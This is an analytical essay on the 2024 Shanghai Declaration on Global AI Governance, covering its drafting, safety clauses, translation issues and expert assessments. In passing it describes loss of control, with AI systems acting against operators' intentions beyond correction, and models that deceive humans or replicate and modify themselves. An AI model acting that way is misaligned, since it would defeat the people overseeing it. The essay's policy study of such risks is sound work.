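# The 2024 Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance and Assessments of It

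## Where the declaration came from and what kind of document it is

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance is a statement of principles on artificial intelligence (AI) that appeared on 4 July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It is about a thousand words long in English, and its five parts cover developing AI, keeping it safe, building a system to govern it, involving the public, and using AI to improve people's lives. The declaration is not a treaty and has no signatures.

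Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and so the city's most senior official, announced the declaration at the opening ceremony, according to Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing-based AI safety organisation whose staff attended. Official and press accounts differ on who issued it, which matters for the document's status. *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony of 2024 World AI Conference* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says "the conference issued" it. Xinhua, the state news agency, used nearly the same words the same day in *Chinese premier urges consensus-building among countries on AI development* (2024). But China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) credits "the city", and Zhu's *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (2024), a report for a Shanghai news site, describes the text as representing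 China's stance.

### The conference and the months before it

The World AI Conference, held every year since 2018, is partly a policy meeting and partly a trade fair. President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter to the first one, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that no premier attended until 2024. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialist comments on the July 2026 conference, reports that Xi gave that year's keynote in person.

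The declaration's direct predecessor is the Global AI Governance Initiative, or 2023 Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing gathering for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative*, sets out one government's position and asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security" and to build consensus through dialogue. Chinese commentators made the connection to Shanghai themselves. *2024 World AI Conference* (He, 2024), a piece for the party newspaper People's Daily, calls the conference an important step in implementing the Initiative. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) describes the declaration's purpose as extending the Initiative's principles and putting them into practice. These sources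 show a Chinese policy carried from one document to the next, and none of them describes a negotiation between governments.

China also took part in a process it did not lead. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States and the European Union. The summit was about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The two most discussed dangers of such models are misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, for example through hacking, fraud or terrorism, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot correct.

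Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) groups the Bletchley signature with two other diplomatic steps: a joint statement on AI governance with France and an intergovernmental AI dialogue with the United States. The dialogue first met in May 2024, the same month that South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul. China did not sign that summit's main text, the Seoul Declaration. Its absence has limited significance, because the declaration came from a leaders' session of only ten countries and the European Union, a much smaller group than Bletchley's, and a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, signed the safety commitments that companies made at Seoul.

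On 1 July 2024, three days before the Shanghai conference opened, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that China had proposed, "Enhancing International Cooperation on Capacity Building of AI". It passed by consensus, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Capacity building means helping countries with fewer resources gain the infrastructure, skills and data to develop, use and govern AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, reports that the United States co-sponsored the resolution along with more than 140 other countries. The resolution called for technology sharing, training data in more languages and safeguards against malicious use.

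In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and China's UN ambassador described that resolution and China's own as complementary. Neither resolution is binding. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* says this of the American one, which it calls the minimum on which all countries agree, and the Chinese one has the same legal weight. But both went through the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat and could have called for a vote, while the Shanghai Declaration went through no comparable process.

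### The July 2024 meeting

For 2024 the organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to the World AI Conference's name. Nine central government ministries and agencies co-hosted it with the city, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024). Xinhua's *2024 World AI Conference on global governance opens in Shanghai* (2024) reports that the conference's stated aims included developing "an open, fair and effective governance mechanism".

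The programme changed along with the name. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance out of 107 in 2024, up from ten out of 133 the year before. Their share nearly doubled, from under 8 percent to 14 percent. Safety also came up at the opening and closing ceremonies. Most of the programme was about other things, though, and industry was a large part of the conference. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024) lists 24 industrial projects worth over 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) among the notable results.

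Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranked official in China, opened the meeting with a speech built around three proposals, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised:

- **Cooperation on innovation.** Countries should do research together, let data flow across borders, trade freely in equipment and keep supply chains stable. This was a pointed request at a time when the United States was restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.
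- **Inclusive development.** Countries should help developing nations with capacity building, widen access to networks, computing power and data, and offer cheap AI services to small firms and the public.
- **Joint governance.** Countries should coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, and set up "an international mechanism with universal participation", so that AI stays safe, reliable and controllable.

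Two of the three are about access to technology. Only the third addresses safety, in general terms, and the ministry's summary mentions neither misuse nor loss of control. Li had been more direct in January 2024 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he described human control over AI as a red line.

About 1,000 people attended the opening. The ministry's wording makes clear that this was the whole audience, though Xinhua's English report could be taken to mean 1,000 foreign guests. The ministry names three of the foreign guests: Luís Roberto Barroso, president of Brazil's Supreme Court; Dilma Rousseff, president of the New Development Bank, a lender founded by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa; and Gerd Müller, head of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). None of the three attended with the power to commit a government to a text on AI.

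Concordia AI reports that China also held a separate ministerial roundtable, where more than 30 nations discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety, or limits nobody should cross. It was the first such meeting at the conference. It may have been the most interesting event in Shanghai that week for AI safety, but it is poorly documented. The Foreign Ministry and Xinhua did not mention it in their reports on the opening day. Concordia AI's review does not list the countries, specify the bottom lines or record agreement on any. It also does not connect the roundtable to the declaration, which it describes only as published by the conference, so the roundtable is not evidence that those governments supported the text.

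### Who agreed to what

The English text of the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, is worded like an agreement between parties. Seven of its sentences begin with "we agree", and others start with "we resolve" or "we decide". The text never specifies who "we" are.

The wording leaves unclear who "we" are. In several places "we" seems to mean people outside government, with governments as the audience. "We" encourage countries to make laws suited to their national conditions, respect every country's right to independent development, and look forward to positive responses from governments, scientists and industry. Yet "we" also agree to strengthen regulatory and accountability mechanisms for AI, which executives and academics could hardly do themselves. Perhaps the drafters wanted the text to sound like an intergovernmental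 declaration without having governments as parties. Or they may have used "we" loosely to mean everyone of goodwill at the conference. The text fits either reading, and under neither could anyone hold a specific party to a promise.

The rest of the machinery is missing too. The English text has:

- no list of signatories or participating governments, and no procedure for joining
- no depositary, meaning a government or organisation that keeps the original and records who has joined
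- no secretariat or other body with the job of carrying it out
- no deadline, reporting duty or date for a review

The last paragraph says that implementation "requires our joint efforts" and stops there.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. The declaration doesn't identify any states as parties, so it is not a treaty and creates no legal duty for China, for the countries whose officials came to Shanghai, or for the companies that exhibited there.

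The Shanghai Declaration's lack of legal force is a weak criticism by itself, since many useful diplomatic texts are not binding. A stronger criticism is that it doesn't list the participants on whose behalf it was issued. The Bletchley Declaration, which is also not a treaty and also lacks a secretariat, lists 28 countries and the European Union, with China among them. Anyone can therefore take a sentence from it and check whether Britain, Kenya or China has acted accordingly. The Shanghai text doesn't allow that check for any country, except possibly China.

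### Did participants endorse it?

The declaration had no signatories, but state media suggested that it had support. In *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024), Xinhua reported that "China's proposal for global AI governance has been widely endorsed" by conference attendees, and quoted three people from outside the Chinese system in support.

Sassine Ghazi, chief executive of the American chip-design software company Synopsys, said the best approach was to "work together globally". George Chen, an analyst at the Washington consultancy the Asia Group, called for a global consensus to stop AI from becoming a weapon. He also found it understandable that Washington would seek an advantage over Beijing. Jose Roberto, Brazil's deputy consul-general in Shanghai, spoke of the gap between developing and developed countries. He said he was excited about collaboration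 and planned to visit Chinese AI institutions.

None of the three mentions the declaration in Xinhua's quotations. They favour international cooperation on AI, which is much easier to favour than a specific text with its own view of data flows and national sovereignty. Only Roberto, a deputy consul-general, represents a government, and describing a programme of visits does not mean that government has adopted the declaration. The article's other speakers are Chinese: the science minister Yin Hejun, the vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu and Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

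Other accounts add little evidence that the declaration was "widely endorsed". Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Huanqiu in *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧* (2024) ("China contributes wisdom to global AI governance") that it had drawn an active response from all quarters, but did not say from whom. UNIDO's Shanghai office listed the declaration's release among the achievements of the opening ceremony, which reports the release but does not endorse the text. The Foreign Ministry and Xinhua report no formal adoption by a foreign government, though they would have had every reason to publicise one. The phrase is best read as describing the mood at a conference that China hosted.

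At most, the declaration has authority as a statement of China's position. The premier was at the event where Chen announced it, central ministries co-hosted that event, and the Foreign Ministry posted the full text the same day. A diplomat could reasonably quote it to Chinese officials. But even as a statement of China's position, it is weakened by having been issued by a conference, whereas the Chinese government issued the 2023 Initiative in its own name. Concordia AI raised the same problem about the action plan that the conference released in 2025, saying that its practical impact was uncertain, partly because the central government had not issued it directly.

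## What the declaration says on safety and on cooperation

The declaration has a two-paragraph introduction, five numbered parts and a closing paragraph. Development gets the most space, and safety comes second.

| Part | Paragraphs | Words (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Promoting AI development | 7 | 340 |
| 2. Maintaining AI safety | 5 | 270 |
| 3. Developing the AI governance system | 3 | 125 |
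| 4. Strengthening public participation and improving literacy | 2 | 60 |
| 5. Improving quality of life and increasing social well-being | 2 | 65 |

Part 4 promises public consultation on AI decisions and more public education. Part 5 covers the use of AI for the environment, healthcare and elderly care. Part 1 covers research, training, jobs and the use of AI in industry, and contains most of the clauses on international cooperation. Roberts (2024), in *China’s ambitions for global AI governance*, found little detail in the declaration beyond a general emphasis on safety and inclusive cooperation. That assessment is fair overall, though some clauses are much more detailed than others.

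### The safety clauses

The safety part opens by attaching great importance to AI safety, "especially to data security and privacy protection". Readers who know AI safety from the Bletchley summit would probably expect it to start with something else. Three paragraphs later, the declaration returns to personal data, mentioning its theft and leaking in the same sentence as terrorism.

| Subject | Verb | Who is to act | What they are to do |
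|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection and privacy | "agree" | "we" | Promote data protection rules, make national policies work together, protect personal information |
| Reliable AI | "recognize the need" | not stated | Strengthen regulation, develop AI that people can review, monitor and trace |
| AI against AI risks | "will" | "we" | Use AI to prevent AI risks, with humans deciding and supervising |
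| Laws, testing, ethics review | "encourage" | countries | Make laws and norms, test AI by risk level, review the ethics of science and technology |
| Industry norms | "encourage" | not stated | Write quicker and more flexible norms of self-discipline |
| Cybersecurity | "resolve" | "we" | Make systems more secure, prevent hacking and malware |
| Disinformation | "decide" | "we" | Jointly combat AI-made disinformation and manipulation of public opinion |
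| Terrorism and organised crime | "will" | "we" | Keep such groups from using AI illegally, combat theft of personal information |
| Ethical norms | "agree" | "we" | Promote norms with broad international consensus, prevent misuse |

The declaration contains no deadlines or checks, so its verbs are the main sign of how firm each clause is. The firmest, "resolve" and "decide", appear only in the clauses on cybersecurity and disinformation. For testing, which a safety engineer would probably care about most, the declaration uses "encourage" and assigns the work to countries rather than to "we". The verbs may partly be the translator's choice, so they are weak evidence on their own, but translation less easily explains the switch from "we" to "countries".

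The declaration calls for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored and traced" but defines none of these terms. As engineering requirements, they could mean that inspectors examine a system before release, that someone monitors it in use, and that investigators can trace a failure to the model and the company behind it. Tracing could equally mean surveillance, in which a piece of text is traced to the user who generated it.

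The clause on using AI to prevent AI risks might cover filters that block dangerous answers or models that monitor other models. Its condition, "human decision-making and supervision", is the closest the declaration comes to requiring human control over AI, but it applies only to AI tools used for governance.

The disinformation clause depends on "international and domestic legal frameworks", so each country's law determines what counts as manipulating public opinion. The 2023 Initiative, in the Chinese text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opposed using an advantage in AI to spread disinformation and interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The Shanghai clause still covers disinformation but no longer mentions foreign interference, so a government could cite it against its own citizens as easily as against a foreign influence campaign.

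### Carrying out the testing clause

The clause encourages countries, in light of their national conditions, to set up a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote an earlier version from the 2023 Initiative. There the wording was "we should promote" such a system, along with separate management for different tiers and categories of AI. A government that wanted to carry out the Shanghai version would have to decide at least five things:

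- which harms count, for example bad medical advice, help with cyberattacks, discrimination or banned political speech
- what sets the risk level: how people use the system, what it can do, how many users it has or how much computing power went into training it
- who runs the tests, and how much access to the model they get
- whether to test only before release or again after each update
- what result counts as failure, and whether a system that fails stays off the market

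The declaration leaves all five open, so two governments could both do what the clause encourages and still treat the same general chatbot differently. A government that ranks AI by use might put the chatbot in a low tier as a consumer product and never test whether it could help someone make a pathogen. One that ranks by capability might put it in the top tier and delay its release for months of testing.

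China made these choices for chatbots and image generators open to the public in rules that predate the declaration. According to Concordia AI, a developer tests the model against a bank of questions, regulators get access before launch to verify the results, and both provincial and national authorities have to approve it. In 2024, 238 systems registered, bringing the total since the rules began to 302.

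The content of the tests is more contentious. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the Chinese standard behind them, notes that some of its risks, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, are widely recognised abroad, while others concern China's political system and history. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines the later national version, which lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. A set of sample questions, partly written by a key body in drafting the standard, treats advocacy for human rights as a possible threat to state power.

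The same researchers asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots recommended none and described the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's recommended some and added praise for the government's work. One question to three models is weak evidence of how Chinese chatbots behave in general. The standard is better evidence because it is an official test that models must pass before launch, and political content comes first in it.

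The 2024 version covers more than censorship. Wasil and Durgin quote a passage from it on the care providers should take with models that can deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. China could build serious tests on that passage or ignore it, and either choice would be compatible with the Shanghai clause.

### Safety, security and control in translation

Chinese has one common word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Not All anquan Is the Same*, explains the difference with a rule of thumb from the researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety means the system doesn't harm its surroundings, and security means threats in the surroundings don't harm it.

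Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose engineers have mitigated every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and changes how the car perceives the road. Reviewers who use *anquan* for both hazards and attacks may examine the hazard analysis thoroughly and never ask about the attacker.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which helps explain why the declaration's safety section includes data theft, hacking and terrorism. English speakers would mostly call these security problems.

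Official translators have rendered the Chinese word *anquan* as both "security" and "safety". The Foreign Ministry's English version of the 2023 Initiative has "development and security", while the Shanghai text has "AI safety". Concordia AI noticed that the official English text from a major Communist Party meeting later in July 2024 also used "safety", unlike some earlier documents. The Chinese word is the same in both translations, so the change in English doesn't by itself show a move towards the international AI safety agenda. CSET's translators mostly used "safety" for a generative AI standard whose own English title has "basic security requirements", because the standard was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse.

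"Controllability", or *kekong* (可控), is harder to define. The declaration's introduction lists it with safety, reliability and fairness, in the same order as the 2023 Initiative. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati of Germany's Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that control can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

A chatbot can be controllable in one sense and not in another. It is politically controllable if it never departs from the party's position on Taiwan. It is technically controllable if its operators can correct it or shut it down. It is controllable in the supply-chain sense if no foreign government can cut off the chips it runs on. This last sense has practical consequences in China, where the final generative AI standard added a security assessment of the supply chain for models' hardware, according to CSET.

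Chinese has a separate term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控). Arcesati identifies a July 2026 speech as Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. The drafters could certainly have meant "controllability" in the technical sense, since Premier Li had already spoken about human control at Davos, but the word alone doesn't show that they did.

### Cooperation, export controls and sovereignty

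The governance part supports the United Nations as "the main channel" for a global mechanism and calls for more representation for developing countries. Cai argues that the UN's broad membership could reduce the fragmentation of AI governance, and that China's documents don't limit cooperation to "membership". This is a reasonable point against the Bletchley and Seoul summits, where the hosts chose whom to invite. A report from Fudan University warns that without effective cooperation, developing countries could long remain suppliers of data, consumers of products and followers of other countries' rules. But the declaration doesn't specify which UN body would do the work or what powers it would have.

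Critics object to the role the declaration gives states. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* argues that China has consistently promoted a state-centred idea of governance that constrains individual rights. The declaration's wording gives this some support. It mentions rights twice, both times as rights of countries: equal rights to develop and use AI, and the right to independent development. It does not mention human rights. Companies, researchers and individuals may play "their due roles", but the declaration does not define those roles.

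The phrase "avoid technical barriers" bears most directly on the dispute over chips. In trade policy, a technical barrier is usually a product rule that keeps out imports. But a Xinhua commentary on Huanqiu's site quoted the clause just after opposing "small yard, high fence", Washington's phrase for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. It also condemned unilateral sanctions. Li's call for free trade in equipment, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported, also fits a reading of the phrase as an objection to export controls.

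ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* quotes a Chinese complaint at the UN Security Council in 2023 that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs". The 2023 Initiative also opposed such groups, which The Diplomat (2023) read as implicit criticism of US export controls. The Shanghai text is less blunt and mentions neither clubs nor any particular country.

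China argues that countries can't have equal opportunities in AI if one of them decides who may buy the hardware. Critics say China wants technology in exchange for cooperating on safety. The Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI’s Future* described the Communist Party as ruling out substantial cooperation with the United States on AI governance while Washington blocked access to the technology. That was too strong, since Concordia AI records that the two countries agreed in November 2024, with controls still in place, to maintain human control over nuclear weapons. The clause is also weak because Washington defends its controls on national security grounds, and the declaration offers no way to tell a legitimate security restriction from a barrier.

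Chinese companies also have a commercial interest in the promise of "fair distribution of AI infrastructure". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) notes that Beijing has historically sought influence by exporting infrastructure, including 5G networks and facial recognition systems. Countries short of computing power may still want to buy AI infrastructure from Chinese companies.

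The declaration favours a "free and orderly" flow of data "in accordance with the law". A government that lets companies send data abroad and one that makes them store it at home could both claim to comply, since each would be following its own law.

The clause on testing and certification is more practical, but it covers only the sharing of "policies and practices", not the sharing of test results or the acceptance of another country's certificates. At the 2026 conference, John Higgins, chair of the International AI Governance Association, told the news outlet China Economic Net about work to turn principles into practical deliverables. The Associated Press of Pakistan's *Can China’s Artificial Intelligence governance experience travel?*, which reports his remarks, gives as examples certificates and test reports that regulators can accept. A Kenyan regulator couldn't do much with a Chinese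 certificate without knowing how far the test measured political content, reliability or help with cyberattacks.

The last paragraph of part 1 calls on AI sellers to obey the laws of the countries that receive their products, and to respect those countries' social systems, traditions and values. This is in substance a sovereignty clause, though the English text never uses the word "sovereignty". China's case for it is strong up to a point, since a Chinese company in Brazil should follow Brazilian law just as an American company in China should follow Chinese law. Lingua Sinica's *AI Governance Agreement* gives a more suspicious reading of such language, in which "respecting national sovereignty" in party usage typically signals standards centred on the state, not on citizens. The Diplomat links it to "cyber sovereignty", under which China claims a right to censor the internet tightly. The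 clause would help a government that wanted foreign chatbots to censor their answers as much as it would help European regulators enforce privacy law on a Chinese chatbot.

### The Bletchley comparison and the gaps

China had accepted more specific language at Bletchley. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the British government published in 2023, identifies particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and assigns developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

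Like the Shanghai text, the Bletchley Declaration sets no capability thresholds, and it only encourages developers to be open about their plans. It also allows for differences in "national circumstances", so that qualification in the Shanghai text isn't unique to China. Cai calls China's position largely consistent with Bletchley's. This is true of the shared interest in international cooperation, but the two texts differ greatly on frontier AI, which the Shanghai declaration doesn't mention.

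The declaration also doesn't mention loss of control, although people at the conference were thinking about it. The Xinhua commentary on Huanqiu's site quotes Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warning that AI out of control would mean conflict between silicon-based and carbon-based life. The declaration doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, and its clause on terrorists refers only to "illegal activities". It sets no capability level at which a developer should test more, add safeguards or stop. It also omits the 2023 Initiative's appeal for caution with military AI.

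The declaration gives developers no duties of their own. It encourages industry self-discipline and promises accountability for "the use of AI technologies", which may not cover a company that has trained a dangerous model but not yet released it.

One possible explanation, from Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group in DigiChina's forum, is that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority while Chinese models lagged. That fits the declaration's focus on data and misuse. It can't be the whole explanation, because China had accepted the Bletchley Declaration's language on control, and the standard that warned about deceptive and self-replicating models appeared five months before the Shanghai conference.

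## How Concordia AI and other observers assessed it

Few specialists have written about the declaration at length. Concordia AI was among those closest to it. Its staff heard Chen announce the text, and it held its own forum at the same conference the next day.

Concordia AI also works on AI safety in China. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models with the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. A Concordia AI manager helped write the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

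These ties give Concordia AI knowledge that outsiders lack, but also some reason to be tactful, because it holds its forum at a conference that the city of Shanghai co-hosts. Its praise for Chinese policy therefore deserves somewhat less weight, and its criticisms, such as its doubts about the 2025 Action Plan, probably deserve more.

### The forum of 5 July 2024

The forum had four themes: safety research, safety testing, guidance for policymakers and international cooperation. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened it. According to Concordia AI's summary, he referred to the 2023 Initiative, the Bletchley Declaration and the city's own AI industry policy. The summary does not record him mentioning the Shanghai Declaration, which the city's party secretary had announced a day earlier.

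None of the more than 20 other speakers in the summary evaluates the declaration either. This is weak evidence of a low opinion, because the text was a day old and the organisers had presumably fixed the programme before it came out. But the speakers did discuss the problems that the declaration's safety clauses cover, and their views give a standard for judging it.

The researchers were blunt. Four panellists, from the University of California, Berkeley, Shanghai AI Lab, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, agreed that existing alignment techniques can't ensure that models are safe. (Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend.) If they were right, the declaration's call for "reliable AI technologies" was a call for something nobody yet knew how to build, at least for the most capable models. More research is the obvious remedy, and two speakers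 put a number on it:

- Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, proposed that 10 percent of AI research and development should go to safety.
- Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported a third.

The declaration contains no figure at all, and no promise to pay for safety research.

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, set out what he calls the "45-degree law". On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, development should follow the diagonal, so that safety improves about as fast as capability. This rule is more demanding than the declaration's general call to promote AI while ensuring safety, since a developer whose models got much more capable without getting safer would clearly break it. But nobody has agreed on units for either axis, so for now a company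 can choose measures that show it complying.

In the session on testing, participants considered existing safety evaluations insufficient and ad hoc. Chris Meserole, head of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, asked for a "shared vocabulary" so that a term like "red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would mean the same thing everywhere. The declaration proposes that countries share testing "policies and practices", which would first require such a vocabulary.

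Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, pointed out limits of governing AI by risk and said China's strategy was based on values instead. The declaration had just encouraged countries to test AI by risk level. The two positions are compatible, but a government official reading both would be unsure which one China was recommending.

On international cooperation, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment preferred "safety in parallel" to "safety by agreement". He thought national leaders might struggle to agree on AI safety right away, so Chinese and American experts should start by comparing best practices, which could help prepare for a high-level agreement. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention, in which states agree on broad principles and a process for turning them into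 detailed protocols. The declaration sets out principles but no such process. This omission matters less under Sheehan's approach, provided China and other countries are doing the safety work at home.

### Concordia AI's own reading

In its review of 2024, Concordia AI gives the declaration one sentence, saying that it advocates preventing the misuse of AI for hacking and by terrorists. This is a natural choice for an organisation concerned with frontier risks. It is also generous, because the two sentences on such misuse take up fewer than 60 of the declaration's thousand or so words, and the 2023 Initiative had already called for joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised crime.

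Concordia AI put the sentence about the declaration in its review's section on diplomacy, next to speeches at Davos and the G20. The section on domestic governance covers standards, local laboratories and chatbot registration, but does not discuss the declaration.

Concordia AI's most concrete evidence of a change at the conference is its count of safety and governance forums, which rose from ten in 2023 to 15 in 2024. Their share of the programme rose partly because there were five more of them and partly because the programme was smaller. Ten forums would have made up 9 percent of the 2024 total, a larger share than in 2023. The declaration can't have caused the increase in forums, since it came out at the same conference. If it had raised interest in safety, the effect should have appeared the following year, when Concordia AI counted 16.

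The count of safety forums is a fair measure of what the organisers were willing to put on the programme, but not of the quality of the discussion, the seniority of the speakers or what companies did afterwards. It also misses discussion of safety in forums on other subjects. Concordia AI found no safety forum at the 2024 Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, but speakers in two of the AI sessions there raised the subject. In 2025 the Shanghai conference devoted one of its plenary sessions to safety for the first time, which was a bigger change than one additional forum suggests.

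### Assessments from elsewhere

Two scholars assessed the declaration directly in articles for East Asia Forum, a policy website, and they disagree. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, credits it with "concrete strategies" for cooperation among governments and other groups, and sees it as part of a coherent set of Chinese documents. Huw Roberts, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks it "carries little significance" when read alone.

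The declaration's text supports Roberts on concreteness. The strategies Cai attributes to China's documents as a whole include testing by risk level and "agile governance", but the declaration doesn't explain how anyone would carry out either. Although her assessment is favourable, Cai also sees a weakness in implementation. She concedes that China has long lagged in building international mechanisms, and that its proposals run into difficulty because of a lack of platforms and what she calls ideological biases.

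Most of what Roberts writes is about Chinese policy in general and doesn't settle whether the declaration itself is useful. He argues that China was reacting to events more than leading them. Western states had written many of the early AI principles, sometimes with the aim of excluding China. ChatGPT then took Beijing by surprise, and AI governance became a priority for world leaders, so China risked exclusion again. He also finds that China preaches inclusion while mostly building partnerships against Western dominance.

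Two other studies use the declaration as evidence of China's position on the United Nations. *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), from the East Asian Institute in Singapore, groups it with the 2023 Initiative as a text that China launched through its own platforms to promote the UN's role. In *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, a report for the Dutch LeidenAsiaCentre, Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) note that China supports a new UN body on AI but has given few details of its mandate or functions. They infer that Beijing isn't ready to move quickly to binding treaties or new oversight institutions.

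Vagueness alone would be weak evidence for that inference, since conference texts are usually vague. But Qiao-Franco and van Beek also draw on remarks by Chinese ambassadors, who described the UN's immediate role as hosting discussion and wanted to leave countries free to make their own rules. They doubt that such large conferences project Chinese views effectively, because few high-level Western participants attended in 2024.

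Sheehan (2024) did not mention the declaration in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, published less than eight weeks after the conference. He argued that concern about catastrophic risks was gaining ground among Chinese scientists and officials. He had been in Shanghai, and he described the conference as the largest platform yet for that concern. He covered the speeches there, a policy report from Shanghai AI Lab, and a Communist Party decision later that month. His view of Chinese policy was fairly hopeful, but the declaration was apparently not among his reasons.

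### Safety measures after July 2024

China took several steps on AI safety after the declaration, and some match its clauses. This is weak evidence that the declaration influenced them, because the 2023 Initiative, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul company commitments address many of the same issues. A measure that cited the declaration, or adopted something from it that the earlier texts lack, would be better evidence.

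The Third Plenum of the party's Central Committee, held from 15 to 18 July 2024, offers a competing explanation for everything that came later. This meeting sets domestic goals about once every five years, and its 2024 decision called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan points out that the clause appears among measures on disasters, food and drug safety and biosecurity, which suggests that the party had large-scale threats to the public in mind. Chinese officials have to act on such a decision but had no comparable duty to act on the declaration.

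On 8 July 2024, four days after Chen's announcement, several bureaus of the city government set up the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* describes it as a partnership between Shanghai AI Lab's governance research centre and a municipal centre that tests and certifies information security. Planning for the laboratory must have started before the announcement, because government bureaus don't normally create a laboratory in four days.

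Beijing's city government founded a similar institute on 3 September without having issued a declaration. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, offer a more likely motive for both cities. They write that several groups appeared to be competing to become China's national AI safety institute. By January 2025, Concordia AI had seen no news of the Shanghai laboratory's work.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. It divides risks into those inherent in AI (in models and algorithms, data, and whole systems) and those that arise in its use (cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks). Unlike the declaration, it covers the risks that AI could help with biological weapons or become uncontrollable. Its technical countermeasures mostly don't address these dangers, though Concordia AI notes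 that the framework calls for research into explaining how models work and for sharing information about safety incidents.

TC260 presented the framework as part of implementing the 2023 Initiative. None of these measures has a clearer statement of origin, and this one does not mention the declaration. In January 2025 the committee circulated a draft plan of 24 current and future standards, including a proposed guide to guardrails against loss of control. Concordia AI could not tell, in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), whether anyone was writing that guide. Version 2.0 of the framework followed in September 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 later created a working group on AI safety but had not yet updated the plan of standards to match. Concordia AI covered version 3.0 in September 2026.

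**The company commitments.** On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu AI, endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They promised to:

- fund dedicated safety teams
- test their models, including by red-teaming
- protect data
- secure their software and hardware
- be more open and accept outside oversight
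- advance research on frontier safety, especially for AI agents and robots

These commitments are the kind of "self-discipline norms for the industry" that the declaration had encouraged, but their content has closer parallels in other sources. Concordia AI compares them with the commitments that companies made in Seoul two months before the declaration. When the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank that works with the alliance, asked the signatories how they were keeping their commitments, it cited safety policies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

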